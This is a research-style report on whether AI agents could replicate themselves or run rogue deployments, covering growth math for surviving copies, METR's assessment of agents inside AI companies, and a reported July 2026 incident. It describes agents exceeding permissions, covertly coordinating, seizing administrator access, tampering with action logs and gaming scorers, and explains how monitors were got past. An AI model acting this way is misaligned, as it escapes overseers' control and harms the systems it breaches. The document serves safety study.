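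Since *R* is an average, a line can also die out by bad luck when *R* is above 1. If copies make attempts at a steady rate and face the same risk of removal every day, a line that starts from one copy dies out with probability 1/*R*, or 67% when *R* is 1.5. If someone releases ten copies at once, the probability that all ten lines die out is less than 2%. Stopping an outbreak early is therefore much easier than stopping it later.

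Setup skill affects *p*, which is roughly the chance of getting access to a machine multiplied by the chance that the setup then works. Two invented cases show how much this can matter. In both, a copy makes two attempts a day and gets access in 40% of them. In the first, copies survive five days but are bad at setup. In the second, they are good at setup but defenders remove them after a day.

| Invented case | Days survived | Setup works | *R* |
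|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 5 | 20% | 2 × 5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| First case, better setup | 5 | 80% | 2 × 5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Second case | 1 | 90% | 2 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Second case, perfect setup | 1 | 100% | 2 × 1 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.8 |
| Second case, slower removal | 3 | 90% | 2 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 2.16 |

In the first case, better setup alone turns a shrinking population into one that doubles in less than two days. In the second, even perfect setup isn't enough, but two more days of survival would be. Improving setup matters most when the success rate is low, since raising it from 20% to 100% multiplies *R* by five, while raising it from 90% to 100% multiplies *R* by only 1.11.

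The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of machines. Suppose the improved copies in the first case can use only 2,000 machines. As these fill up, more attempts fail because no machine is free, and *R* falls in proportion to the share still available. Growth stops when that share reaches 1/3.2, or 31%, with 1,375 copies running. Perfect setup skill would raise this to 1,500, while doubling the number of machines would raise it to 2,750. These figures assume that a machine becomes available again after its owner removes a copy. If owners also fix the flaw that let the agent in, the supply shrinks and the population eventually declines.

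Setup skill can increase the supply of usable machines, though. An agent that can cope with an old driver, an unusual processor or too little memory has more machines to choose from than one that can only install vLLM on a standard server. A test on one standard machine would not measure this benefit.

Published figures give a rough idea of how often a copy would need to find a suitable target. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days. If *L* is 10 and *p* is Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, *R* exceeds 1 when a copy finds a suitable target more than once every 3.3 days. At Claude Opus 4.6's 81%, the threshold is about one every eight days. Opus was better than Qwen both at gaining access and at copying and setup. If Qwen had matched Opus only in copying and setup, its success rate would have been about 48%, and the threshold would have been one target every 4.8 days.

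The real requirement is probably stricter, because both success rates come from easy targets and such large transfers could get a copy noticed sooner. Making a copy takes an hour at most, so the number of attempts would depend mainly on how often an agent found a suitable GPU server. Air and colleagues did not test that search at scale.

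## Starting unauthorised copies inside an AI company

An agent working inside the company that developed it starts with most of what a copy outside the company would struggle to get. The GPUs, inference servers and container images are already set up, and the employee who launched the agent has credentials to use them.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes a rogue deployment inside the developer's data centre from one that runs exfiltrated weights on outside hardware. Redwood's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that an internal rogue deployment can be substantially worse, because it might give the model far more computing power and let it interfere with the company's work.

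### What the agent already has

Agents start jobs on a company's computers as part of their ordinary work. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use agents at technology companies let the agents inherit all of the user's permissions and act without asking. At an AI company, those permissions usually include access to tools for launching cloud jobs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. One unauthorised agent would have increased that number by about 0.003%.

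The extra copy might not need its own inference server. If it can send requests to the company's existing servers, starting it only requires launching a harness with a prompt. Guan and colleagues' worm launched copies much more reliably when the copies could use a shared pool of servers. A current frontier model working with familiar company tools would presumably fail less often than that worm.

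80,000 Hours reports that two people have to approve any access to model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI. Starting another copy inside either company would probably be easier for a model than getting its weights out.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored them.

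METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the tests behind the assessment, including six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model.

METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means.** Agents could take roughly as much computing power as their user had, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from a casual look.
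- **Motive.** When a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish it or appear to. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular model, but the account had run out of credit. It found a free model online and used that instead. An agent might start extra copies for the same reason, to get past a limit on its resources. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.
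- **Opportunity.** Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Rein got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, though they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes. Models do their hard thinking in text that a monitor can read, so they would find this much more difficult.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. At Anthropic, "small" meant enough computing power for about one copy of a frontier model. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a model pursuing anything substantial within days, or weeks at most.

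The companies had considerable influence over what METR could publish. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and they could redact their own non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor particularly relevant. But the companies could not veto the report. Anthropic could veto a later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's own account.

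The assessment is also getting old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. Agents have since taken on more responsibility. Pistillo and colleagues cite figures in which the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

### Good engineers with poor judgement

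The agents were much better at engineering than at judgement. They completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse when they had to plan strategically, avoid notice or predict what an opponent would do. In another test of judgement, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made none in any of four runs.

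80,000 Hours attributes the pattern to whether an agent can improve through many small attempts with quick feedback. Environment setup fits this description closely. Nearly every command returns some output, and a failed installation usually wastes only time, so the agent can try again. But an agent trying to stay hidden may get no feedback until someone discovers it, and may then have no chance to try again.

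Repetition helps an agent with setup but makes it harder for the agent to stay hidden. An agent that gets a setup right in half of its independent attempts has about a 97% chance of at least one success in five. If it has to take 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of drawing attention, its chance of going unnoticed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 actions, that chance is below 1%.

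This is the main reason a setup score provides little information about a rogue deployment inside a company. Any agent a developer trusts with its research code can presumably install packages and start a service. Improving those skills further would hardly affect how long an unauthorised copy lasted. Better skills might help the agent prepare backup copies, but each backup is also another thing for the company to find.

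### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran commands on computers that nobody had intended them to use. OpenAI had launched the agents in its own tests, and they were trying to pass those tests rather than start copies of their model, so this was not replication.

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data. Some of its tasks were impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers.

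According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They started a container there with access to the underlying machine, and created load balancers, which direct internet traffic to services. Responders later shut down six groups of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, so these details come only from OpenAI.

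The agents were therefore able to create new workloads and cloud resources on live systems, without instructions for those systems or permission to use them. Benchmarks such as *InfraBench* give agents full administrator rights from the start. An agent that can start a container on such a cluster could probably start a harness there too, but it would also need lasting access to an inference server to keep a copy running.

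These agents still depended on OpenAI to keep them running. Many of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. These included the runs of all the main attack coordinators that the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. To sustain themselves, the agents would have had to start new runs to replace those that ended.

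The agents' work outlasted them, and other agents used it. An agent with an impossible task passed its research to another that had the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment similarly helped later agents.

The events are weaker evidence about how well agents can hide. OpenAI traced the activity to its agents only after an alert on 19 July, eleven days after they set up the July message board, but it was not monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Some tampered with the records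 of their own actions, but Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

OpenAI's response also suggests that shutting down every copy of a model may take longer than expected. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the affected family of models were shut down. They then found another version that had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. This was presumably an ordinary deployment that nobody had tried to hide.

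Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This was a personal view, not a METR finding. In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Both views could be right, but Cotra's forecast requires agents to improve quickly at concealment, which has so far been one of their weakest skills.

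### Which skills matter in each threat model

An agent would need quite different skills to spread on its own outside a developer, to set up a rogue deployment inside one, or to spread as a worm launched by a person. The table shows how much success in each case would depend on the agent's own ability at each task. The ratings are rough judgements, and a low rating can mean that someone else has already done the work.

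| Skill | Spreading outside on its own | Running inside the developer | Worm launched by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository setup | Medium | Low | Low |
| Inference serving | High | Low | Medium |
| Cloud deployment | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Obtaining resources | High | Low | High |
| Staying unnoticed | Medium | High | Medium |

Repository setup matters somewhat to an agent spreading on its own, because the agent has to set up its harness and other tools on machines that nobody has prepared. But it rarely has to get an old research project running, since inference servers come with instructions and prebuilt packages. Inside an AI company, working images already exist. A person launching a worm can package the software beforehand, as Guan and colleagues did.

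Many of the older Claude and GPT models in Palisade's experiment failed at inference serving. An independent copy can't avoid this step unless it uses someone else's server, but an agent inside an AI company can probably use servers that are already running. The rating for a worm is in between because its creator can prepare the inference server but can't know every driver and GPU the worm will run on.

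Inside an AI company, starting one extra copy may need only an ordinary job, which agents launch all the time. A lasting deployment would also need restarts, backups and credentials that keep working, which is why cloud deployment skills are rated medium here. An agent outside the company needs those skills if it rents servers, but not if it takes over machines that are already running, as a worm mostly does.

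Obtaining resources is probably the hardest part for an agent on its own, because it needs money or machines and, if its model is closed, the weights. An internal agent can use its user's computing power. That is enough for a small deployment, but a large one would need more than one user's share, which would raise the rating. A worm's creator supplies the weights and the first machine, but the worm then has to find and break into every new host itself, and few machines have a suitable GPU.

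Staying unnoticed also matters for copies outside the company, because machine owners and cloud providers remove the copies they find. But no single owner can see all the copies, and a population can survive if it replaces lost copies quickly enough. The same is true of a computer worm, which its creator can also relaunch. Inside an AI company, one organisation controls the machines, logs and bills, so finding one copy can lead investigators to the rest.

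## How training on code builds setup skill

A model's setup skill can improve even if its developer never trains it to replicate. Training coding agents usually requires thousands of working software environments, and agents now build many of them.

### How a model learns from tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe three stages for coding agents:

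1. The model works on a task in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, run commands and see the output.
2. The training program scores the attempt, for example by running the project's tests.
3. A learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's weights.

Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug eight times, and two of its fixes pass the tests. A common training method scores each pass 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the average, 0.25, which leaves the passes with +0.75 and the failures with −0.25. As *ReSyn* (2026) explains, the update then makes the answers that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

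The algorithm usually reinforces every action in a passing attempt. If the model installed a missing test package before fixing the bug, that command becomes more likely too, so training on bug fixes can teach some setup. It probably teaches less about setup than about editing code, because the project's dependencies are normally in place when the task starts. Agents sometimes install packages anyway. Huang and colleagues report that some of DeepSeek's agents installed newer package releases to look for a ready-made version of the code they were supposed to write.

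Even a small training experiment can require thousands of sandboxes. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) trained models on 1,600 tasks, with 16 tasks per update and eight attempts at each, which took 128 sandboxes per update and 12,800 in total. A single unit of DeepSeek's system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

These environments also have to work. If a package is missing and the tests fail whatever the agent does, the reward contains no information about the agent's code. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports such cases, and its training system stops early when setup fails so that the failure doesn't count against the model. It may be worse if an agent makes the tests pass with a fake package, as agents did in Matter's experiments, because the agent would earn a reward for it.

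### Agents that build the training environments

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of real bug reports, covers only 12 Python repositories, and people set up their environments by hand. SetUpAgent, the system in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, was an early attempt to automate this work. It proposes installation and test commands, runs them in a clean container, revises them up to four times, and accepts the result if at least 95% of the tests pass. It also ignores any package version released after the bug report, which would have saved the AlleleAnalyzer user hours of searching.

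SetUpAgent's designers started with 8,000 widely downloaded Python packages. Of these, 2,377 had a repository with a suitable bug fix, and SetUpAgent got 514 of those working. Further filtering left 885 tasks from 366 repositories. In a smaller run, SetUpAgent took about 30 seconds per repository and set up 44 repositories, but only 11 when it could not revise its commands.

*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents, which explore the repository, write the Dockerfile, write the test script and analyse failures. With GPT-4.1-mini, the system marked 384 of 671 tasks as finished, but human reviewers found only 269 of those valid. Each attempted task cost $0.045 on average, or about $0.11 per valid task.

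*RepoLaunch* covers more languages and also works on Windows. It reports the losses at each stage for six language groups on Linux. Of the 8,100 bug fixes it started with, 3,320 had a reliable description. RepoLaunch built 2,698 of those, but only 1,077 became usable tasks, largely because many of the fixes had no test that failed before the fix and passed after it. The language model cost an average of $1.70 per attempt, or about $5.20 per usable task. The developers of GLM-5, among others, have used RepoLaunch to create tasks, and a later version, GLM-5.2, spread across the emulated devices in Zhou and Freeman's test.

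A more recent project, *Feyospace-v1* (2026), used a strong model to set up the first task from each repository and cheaper models to set up the rest by following its example. The table compares the four systems.

| System | Main model | Attempted | Share that worked | What counted as working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetUpAgent (2025) | GPT-4o-mini | 2,377 repositories | 21.6% | 95% of tests pass |
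| SWE-Factory (2025) | GPT-4.1-mini | 671 tasks | 40.1% | Tests fail before the fix and pass after it |
| RepoLaunch (2026) | GPT-5 | 3,320 tasks | 81.3% | Most tests pass |
| Feyospace-v1 (2026) | Three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 27,502 tasks | 79.0% | Environment builds and tests run |

The models, harnesses, projects and criteria all differ, so the table shows that automated building has become practical but not why.

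Building environments on a large scale is still expensive. For *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent $891,000 building 45,320 Python environments, or about $20 each. They spent another $576,000 collecting solution attempts and removing tasks that were impossible or too easy, which left about 9,000 environments at a total cost of about $160 each. Models trained on successful attempts in these environments kept improving at coding as the researchers added data, with no sign of levelling off.

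This gives developers a strong reason to improve setup agents. A better setup agent produces more environments, which help train a better coding model. That model can then run the next setup agent. DeepSeek already has agents build environments on the same system it uses for training.

### Training Qwen3-8B on setup

In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a model that can run on consumer hardware, directly on environment setup. The model had to write a complete installation script in one reply, without seeing what happened when the script ran.

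The obvious reward would be whether the script worked. But each script would have needed its own container for safety, and similar projects had run up to 512 containers in parallel. The researchers wanted to avoid that cost and complexity, so they had GPT-4.1 read each script and predict the result. The reward was:

- −1 if the reply contained no script
- 0 if GPT-4.1 predicted that the script would stop with an error
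- 1 − *n*/100 otherwise, where *n* is the predicted number of missing imports (with a minimum of 0)

A script with one missing import would therefore earn 0.99, although EnvBench would count it as a failure. The reward strongly encourages writing a script that runs, but only weakly encourages finding the last missing package.

Before this stage, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,500 scripts written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They kept only scripts that had run without an error, so real execution played some part in this earlier training. The table gives the average number of successes per run on EnvBench's Python projects. For Repo2Run, it gives the number of projects solved in at least one of five attempts. For Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, it gives the number of tasks solved in at least one of ten attempts.

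| Model | EnvBench (329) | Repo2Run (420) | Terminal-Bench (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 2.6 | 32 | 8 |
| After imitation only | 13.0 | 98 | 2 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 11.8 | 77 | 9 |
| After both | 19 | 103 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 71 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 106 | 45 |

After both stages, Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4o on EnvBench. *Advancing Environment Setup LLMs through Online Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the study, reported an average of 15.8. All these scores are low partly because the models had no chance to react to errors.

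The Repo2Run result is the better evidence of a general improvement. The researchers used 228 of the EnvBench projects for training, but the Repo2Run projects were all new to the model, and the model's successes on them still tripled.

However, the fully trained model solved only half as many Terminal-Bench tasks as the original. Kovrigin and colleagues conclude that it "maintain[s] reasonable performance" there, which seems generous. Both models solved so few tasks that the drop could be chance, but it is consistent with training that rewarded writing a script in one go. An agent starting an inference server on an unfamiliar machine has to react to errors, as it does in Terminal-Bench.

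Containers may have been impractical for this group, but a large developer could use them. The reinforcement learning ran for 45 updates with batches of 64, so it used at least 2,880 scripts. DeepSeek's system starts that many sandboxes in under two minutes on an average day, although installing the software would take longer.

### Learning from real container builds

The closest follow-up, *DockSmith* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), used imitation rather than reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on records of agents building real containers. The researchers kept only records in which the environment finally worked, removed long and repetitive ones, and favoured harder builds. The records included failed commands and their repairs, so the model could learn how to recover from errors as well as what a finished Dockerfile looks like.

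Its success rate on Multi-Docker-Eval rose from 19.5% to 39.7%, slightly above the 37.7% of the much larger DeepSeek-v3.1. The rate for Java rose from 6.7% to 19.0%, but the rate for C stayed at 20.0%.

One example is highline, a Ruby project that needs several system libraries. The original model discovered the missing libraries one at a time and sometimes went back to an older Dockerfile that lacked them. It reached the 50-step limit after 37 errors. After training, the model listed all the libraries at once and finished in five steps with two errors. The researchers chose this example, but average errors per run also fell, from 11.8 to 6.7.

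The improvement did not carry over fully to environment errors in other tasks. On two bug-fixing benchmarks and Terminal-Bench, the trained model resolved 41.2% of its environment errors, compared with 45.8% for the original model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trained model had learned to keep working on such errors, but not always to find the right fix sooner.

Reinforcement learning on real setup results is a natural next step, which Kovrigin et al. and *RepoLaunch* both recommend. Developers with a system like DeepSeek's could do this without a substitute reward.

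### Where the improvement comes from

Setup scores can rise through direct training on setup, transfer from general coding training, or a better harness and stored experience. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Setup result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained on setup | Original model, harness | 0.8% to 5.8% |
| Qwen coding model trained on container builds | Original model, harness | 19.5% to 39.7% |
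| Coding records added to container-building records | Original model, setup data | 34.4% to 35.6% |
| RepoLaunch replaced by SWE-Factory's harness | Models, tasks | 8.9% to 30.6% |
| GPT-5 replaced by Claude Sonnet 5 | RepoLaunch harness, tasks | 79.6% to 90.8% |

The first two rows isolate direct training fairly well, because the researchers tested the same model before and after.

The third row is the closest to a test of transfer from coding. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on container building alone and another on the same records plus half as much bug-fixing data. The second model scored 1.2 percentage points higher, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be chance. Because both models were trained on setup, the comparison also can't show what coding practice achieves by itself. Testing that would require training a model on coding alone and measuring its setup skill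 before and after. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model but report only its coding and Terminal-Bench scores.

The fourth row shows the effect of the harness alone, because Fu and colleagues ran the same models in both systems on Multi-Docker-Eval. The version of RepoLaunch they tested used a single agent with no automatic retry. It was particularly weak on hard tasks, solving 5.3% of them, while the other harness solved 28.4%. Similarly, the tests of SetupX and EnvPilot with and without their memories show the effect of stored experience alone. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) extends this idea by saving a tested set of setup instructions with each repository, so that later agents don't have to work them out again.

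The last row isolates the effect of changing the model, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 differ in size, data and training method, so more practice at setup is only one possible explanation. The same applies to the gains between Claude generations in Palisade's experiment. These comparisons are the most relevant to replication because they involve strong models, but they provide the least evidence about which part of training matters.

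### Could developers hold setup skill back?

If setup skill makes replication easier, a developer might want a model that writes excellent code but is poor at installing software. The main objection is that the two skills are hard to separate, because both depend on diagnosing errors and trying again. A coding agent also needs a working environment to test its code. *RepoLaunch* cites GitTaskBench, a benchmark in which agents failed to set up the environment in 65% of cases, before they had started on the task.

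Some experimental evidence supports this argument. When Zhang and colleagues added container-building records to a fixed amount of coding data, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 49.7% to 51.9%, and the Terminal-Bench score rose from 10.7% to as much as 14.0%. In one bug-fixing task, the model trained on both kinds of data checked early that the testing tool worked, then ran more of the relevant tests. It succeeded in two of four attempts, while the model trained only on coding data failed all four. But the gains were modest, and with twice as much setup data as coding data, the SWE-bench score was slightly lower than with no setup data.

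Other results suggest that the skills can come apart:

- **Strong setup with weaker coding.** The model trained only on container building scored 33.5% on SWE-bench Verified, far below the 49.7% of the model trained only on coding.
- **Better test-writing without better builds.** Fu and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes in test scripts but failed to build the container almost as often as weaker ones. Their models date from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 5's result suggests that newer models have improved at both.
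- **Coding practice without environments.** In *Dockerless* (2026), a trained checker judged each fix without running the project. A model with 9 billion parameters reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the result of training with real tests in containers. *SWE-World* (2026) also avoids containers, by having models predict how the environment would respond.

The last result matters most here because it means a developer could give a model a lot of coding practice without any practice installing software. It doesn't show that the resulting model would be bad at setup. *Dockerless* started from Qwen3.5-9B, the same model that got Llama running on eight of nine types of hardware in Zhou and Freeman's study, and avoiding further practice would not remove the skill it already had.

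Some of that skill probably comes from the earliest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text that includes many installation guides and reports of failed installations. *APTBench* (2025) uses such documents from 489 research repositories to test whether models at this stage can plan a setup and handle errors. A developer could remove such documents from the training text, but they also contain much of what a programmer needs to know about the software.

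It therefore seems possible to slow the growth of setup skill relative to coding skill, but difficult to keep setup skill low in a strong coding model. Doing so would also have a high commercial cost, since customers would have to prepare every environment themselves.

Other people could also restore the skill in an open-weight model with little compute and data. The imitation stage of the Qwen3-8B experiment used one GPU and 2,500 scripts, and raised the average number of successful setups fivefold. A developer can prevent such retraining by keeping its weights private, but users could still recover some of the lost ability with a better harness or a file of notes on past repairs.

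## How much a setup score says about replication

Developers probably can't keep setup skill low in a strong coding model, but they might still use it as a warning sign. Its reliability as a sign depends on whether an agent needs setup skill to replicate, whether that skill is enough, and whether models with higher setup scores replicate more often.

### Whether an agent needs setup skill

An agent that has to build the copy's environment itself can't replicate more often than it succeeds at setup. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5.1 never got an answer from a copy, so its replication rate was zero however well it did the other steps.

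A setup score is a ceiling on a model's replication rate only if the setup test is no harder than the setup that replication requires. Many benchmarks are harder. On EnvBench, the best agent using GPT-4o set up fewer than 7% of the Python projects. Qwen2.5-32B, also released in 2024, copied itself in 70% of its trials at Fudan with the help of a ready-made script, ten times the rate that a 7% ceiling would have allowed.

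An agent can also avoid much of the setup work:

| Shortcut | Work it removes | What the agent still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A container image that a person built beforehand | Installing packages and matching their versions | Enough memory, a suitable driver and software for running containers |
| Installation scripts that a person wrote | Working out the commands | Repairs when a script fails on an unexpected machine |
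| A model that a company hosts online | Copying weights and running an inference server | An account, which the company can close |
| Inference servers already running inside the developer | Copying weights and running an inference server | Continued access to those servers |

Guan and colleagues' worm gives the best measure of how much such shortcuts help. It failed five times as often when a copy needed its own inference server as when it could use a shared one.

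Using a hosted model is probably the easiest option, because the agent only has to install a harness, which is a fairly small program. It also makes the copies easy to stop, since they all fail when the company closes the account. Copies that don't depend on anyone else's servers or scripts need the most setup skill and are also the hardest to shut down.

### Whether setup skill is enough

Setup skill alone isn't enough for replication. In the main experiment by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B never failed at setup once the weights had reached the target, but only 19% of its runs ended with a working copy because the others failed at earlier stages.

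Setup skill comes much closer to being enough for replication when someone else provides the rest. Once Claude Opus 4.6 had administrator access, it produced a working copy in 29 of 35 runs (83%). In that situation, though, the agent is mostly just installing the copy, and whoever provided the machine and the weights has done a large part of the replication.

A high score on a lenient setup test may not even show that an agent can start an inference server. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which reports how the company tested the model, describes a set of replication tasks. One task gave the agent an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and required it to load an open language model and make it answer requests over the web. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but scored 0% across 100 trials of the whole set. The same model later built passing environments for 86.0% of the repositories in Repo2Run's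 benchmark.

The contrast overstates the difference between the two skills. Repo2Run had a harness designed for setup, and the project's tests only had to load for an environment to pass. OpenAI's tasks also included work unrelated to installation, such as building a server that relays requests to OpenAI's models. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the 86.0% would probably have expected at least one success in 100 trials.

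### Five models with both kinds of score

At least five of the models in Palisade's experiment also have published results on setup tests. When a model has several results, the table gives a low one and a high one.

| Model | Lower setup score | Higher setup score | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.3% (EnvAgent's benchmark, in Claude Code) | 90.7% (same benchmark, in EnvAgent) | 6% |
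| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% (CORE-Bench Hard, standard harness) | 95.5% (same benchmark, in Claude Code, corrected grading) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% (SetupX's benchmark) | 92% (only one score) | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 7.6% (EnvBench, scripts written in one go) | 79.6% (RepoLaunch's tasks) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.5% (SetupBench repository tasks, worst of three rounds) | 90.7% (same tasks, any of three attempts) | 33% |

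The higher scores suggest that setup skill is a poor indicator of replication ability. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have setup scores within two points of one another, but they produced working copies in 6%, 33% and 81% of runs, respectively. Setup skill looks like a good indicator when the lower scores are included, since GPT-5 ranks last on both measures and Opus 4.6 ranks first on both.

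The correlation between setup and replication is 0.41 with the higher scores and 0.90 with the lower ones. Neither figure means much. With only five models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.74 to 0.95, which includes almost any relationship. A bigger problem is that no two models took the same setup test, so the differences in their setup scores may come from the tests rather than the models.

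GPT-5.1-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5.1, nearly qualifies as a sixth model. In *ResearchEnvBench*, it got 44.2% of AI projects running on a GPU. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs. If the two versions are about equally good at setup, this is evidence against a simple link between setup and replication scores. But the comparison is weak because they are different models and ran in different harnesses. Like the Fudan results, these scores can't show whether setup skill predicts replication any better than general ability does.

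### A study that could settle it

The basic requirement is to give the same models both kinds of test. A good version would work roughly as follows:

1. Every model uses the same harness, with the same time limit and spending limit, on both tests.
2. For the setup test, the models install ordinary software, including some that needs a GPU.
3. For the replication test, they start with access to an isolated machine and have to install the same open-weight model. The machines vary in their drivers, processors and available memory.
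4. The researchers record each stage separately and count refusals apart from failures.
5. The models also take a test of general ability that involves no installation.
6. The researchers use the results to predict how newer models will do, then test those models.

Giving the agents access removes differences in hacking skill, which would otherwise hide the effect of setup skill. The test of general ability shows whether setup scores help predict replication once general ability is accounted for.

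The study would need more models if the relationship is weaker. It would need about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a plain correlation of 0.7 at the 5% significance level. It would need about 30 if the correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is 0.5, and about 86 if it is 0.3. There may not be 86 models that are good enough to succeed sometimes and different enough from one another to count as separate evidence.

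Each model also needs many runs. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 50%. With 100 runs, the interval would narrow to roughly nine points either side. Testing 30 models would then take 3,000 runs. If each run used a target machine with one A100 for an hour, the targets would cost between $3,000 and $6,000 at the prices Air and colleagues give. Running the models would cost extra, but an AI company or a government institute should be able to afford the whole study.

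Another approach would need far fewer models. Researchers could take a small model, train a copy of it on setup as in *DockSmith*, and give both the original and the copy the replication test in isolation. If the trained copy replicated more often while its general ability stayed the same, this would be better evidence than any correlation that setup skill matters. It would not show whether a setup benchmark can distinguish one company's models from another's.

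### What can distort the scores

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. On SetupBench's 54 repository tasks, scores of 91% and 96% differ by only three tasks, which could easily be chance. Tests can saturate quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using two tests of hacking skill because models had saturated them, and that Astra scored 100% on a newer one, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting tried. A saturated setup test can still identify a weak small model, but for leading models, evaluators need harder setup problems, such as those involving unusual hardware.

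Refusals affect replication scores more than setup scores, since few models refuse to install ordinary software. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5.4 succeeded twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 in runs that the models did not refuse, but the two score almost the same if refusals count as failures. A study that counts refusals as failures would therefore partly measure the models' caution, and could miss a real link between setup skill and replication ability.

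Leaving refusals out can still bias the results. Palisade described the task in several ways, and a model may refuse some descriptions more often than others. The remaining runs would then not be a fair sample of what the model would do if it always tried.

Adjusting for refusals can change scores a lot in other fields too. On a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, Astra's score rose from 48.4% to 63.5% after the adjustment. If OpenAI left out the questions Astra refused, Astra must have refused about 24% of all the questions. Developers can instead test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses. But that version isn't always more capable. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40.

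Weak elicitation lowers either score. In its review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Air and colleagues did not tune their harnesses or train any model for replication, and they think doing either could raise the success rates. Developers have spent years improving harnesses for coding and setup. Part of the gap between high setup scores and low replication scores may reflect this difference in effort.

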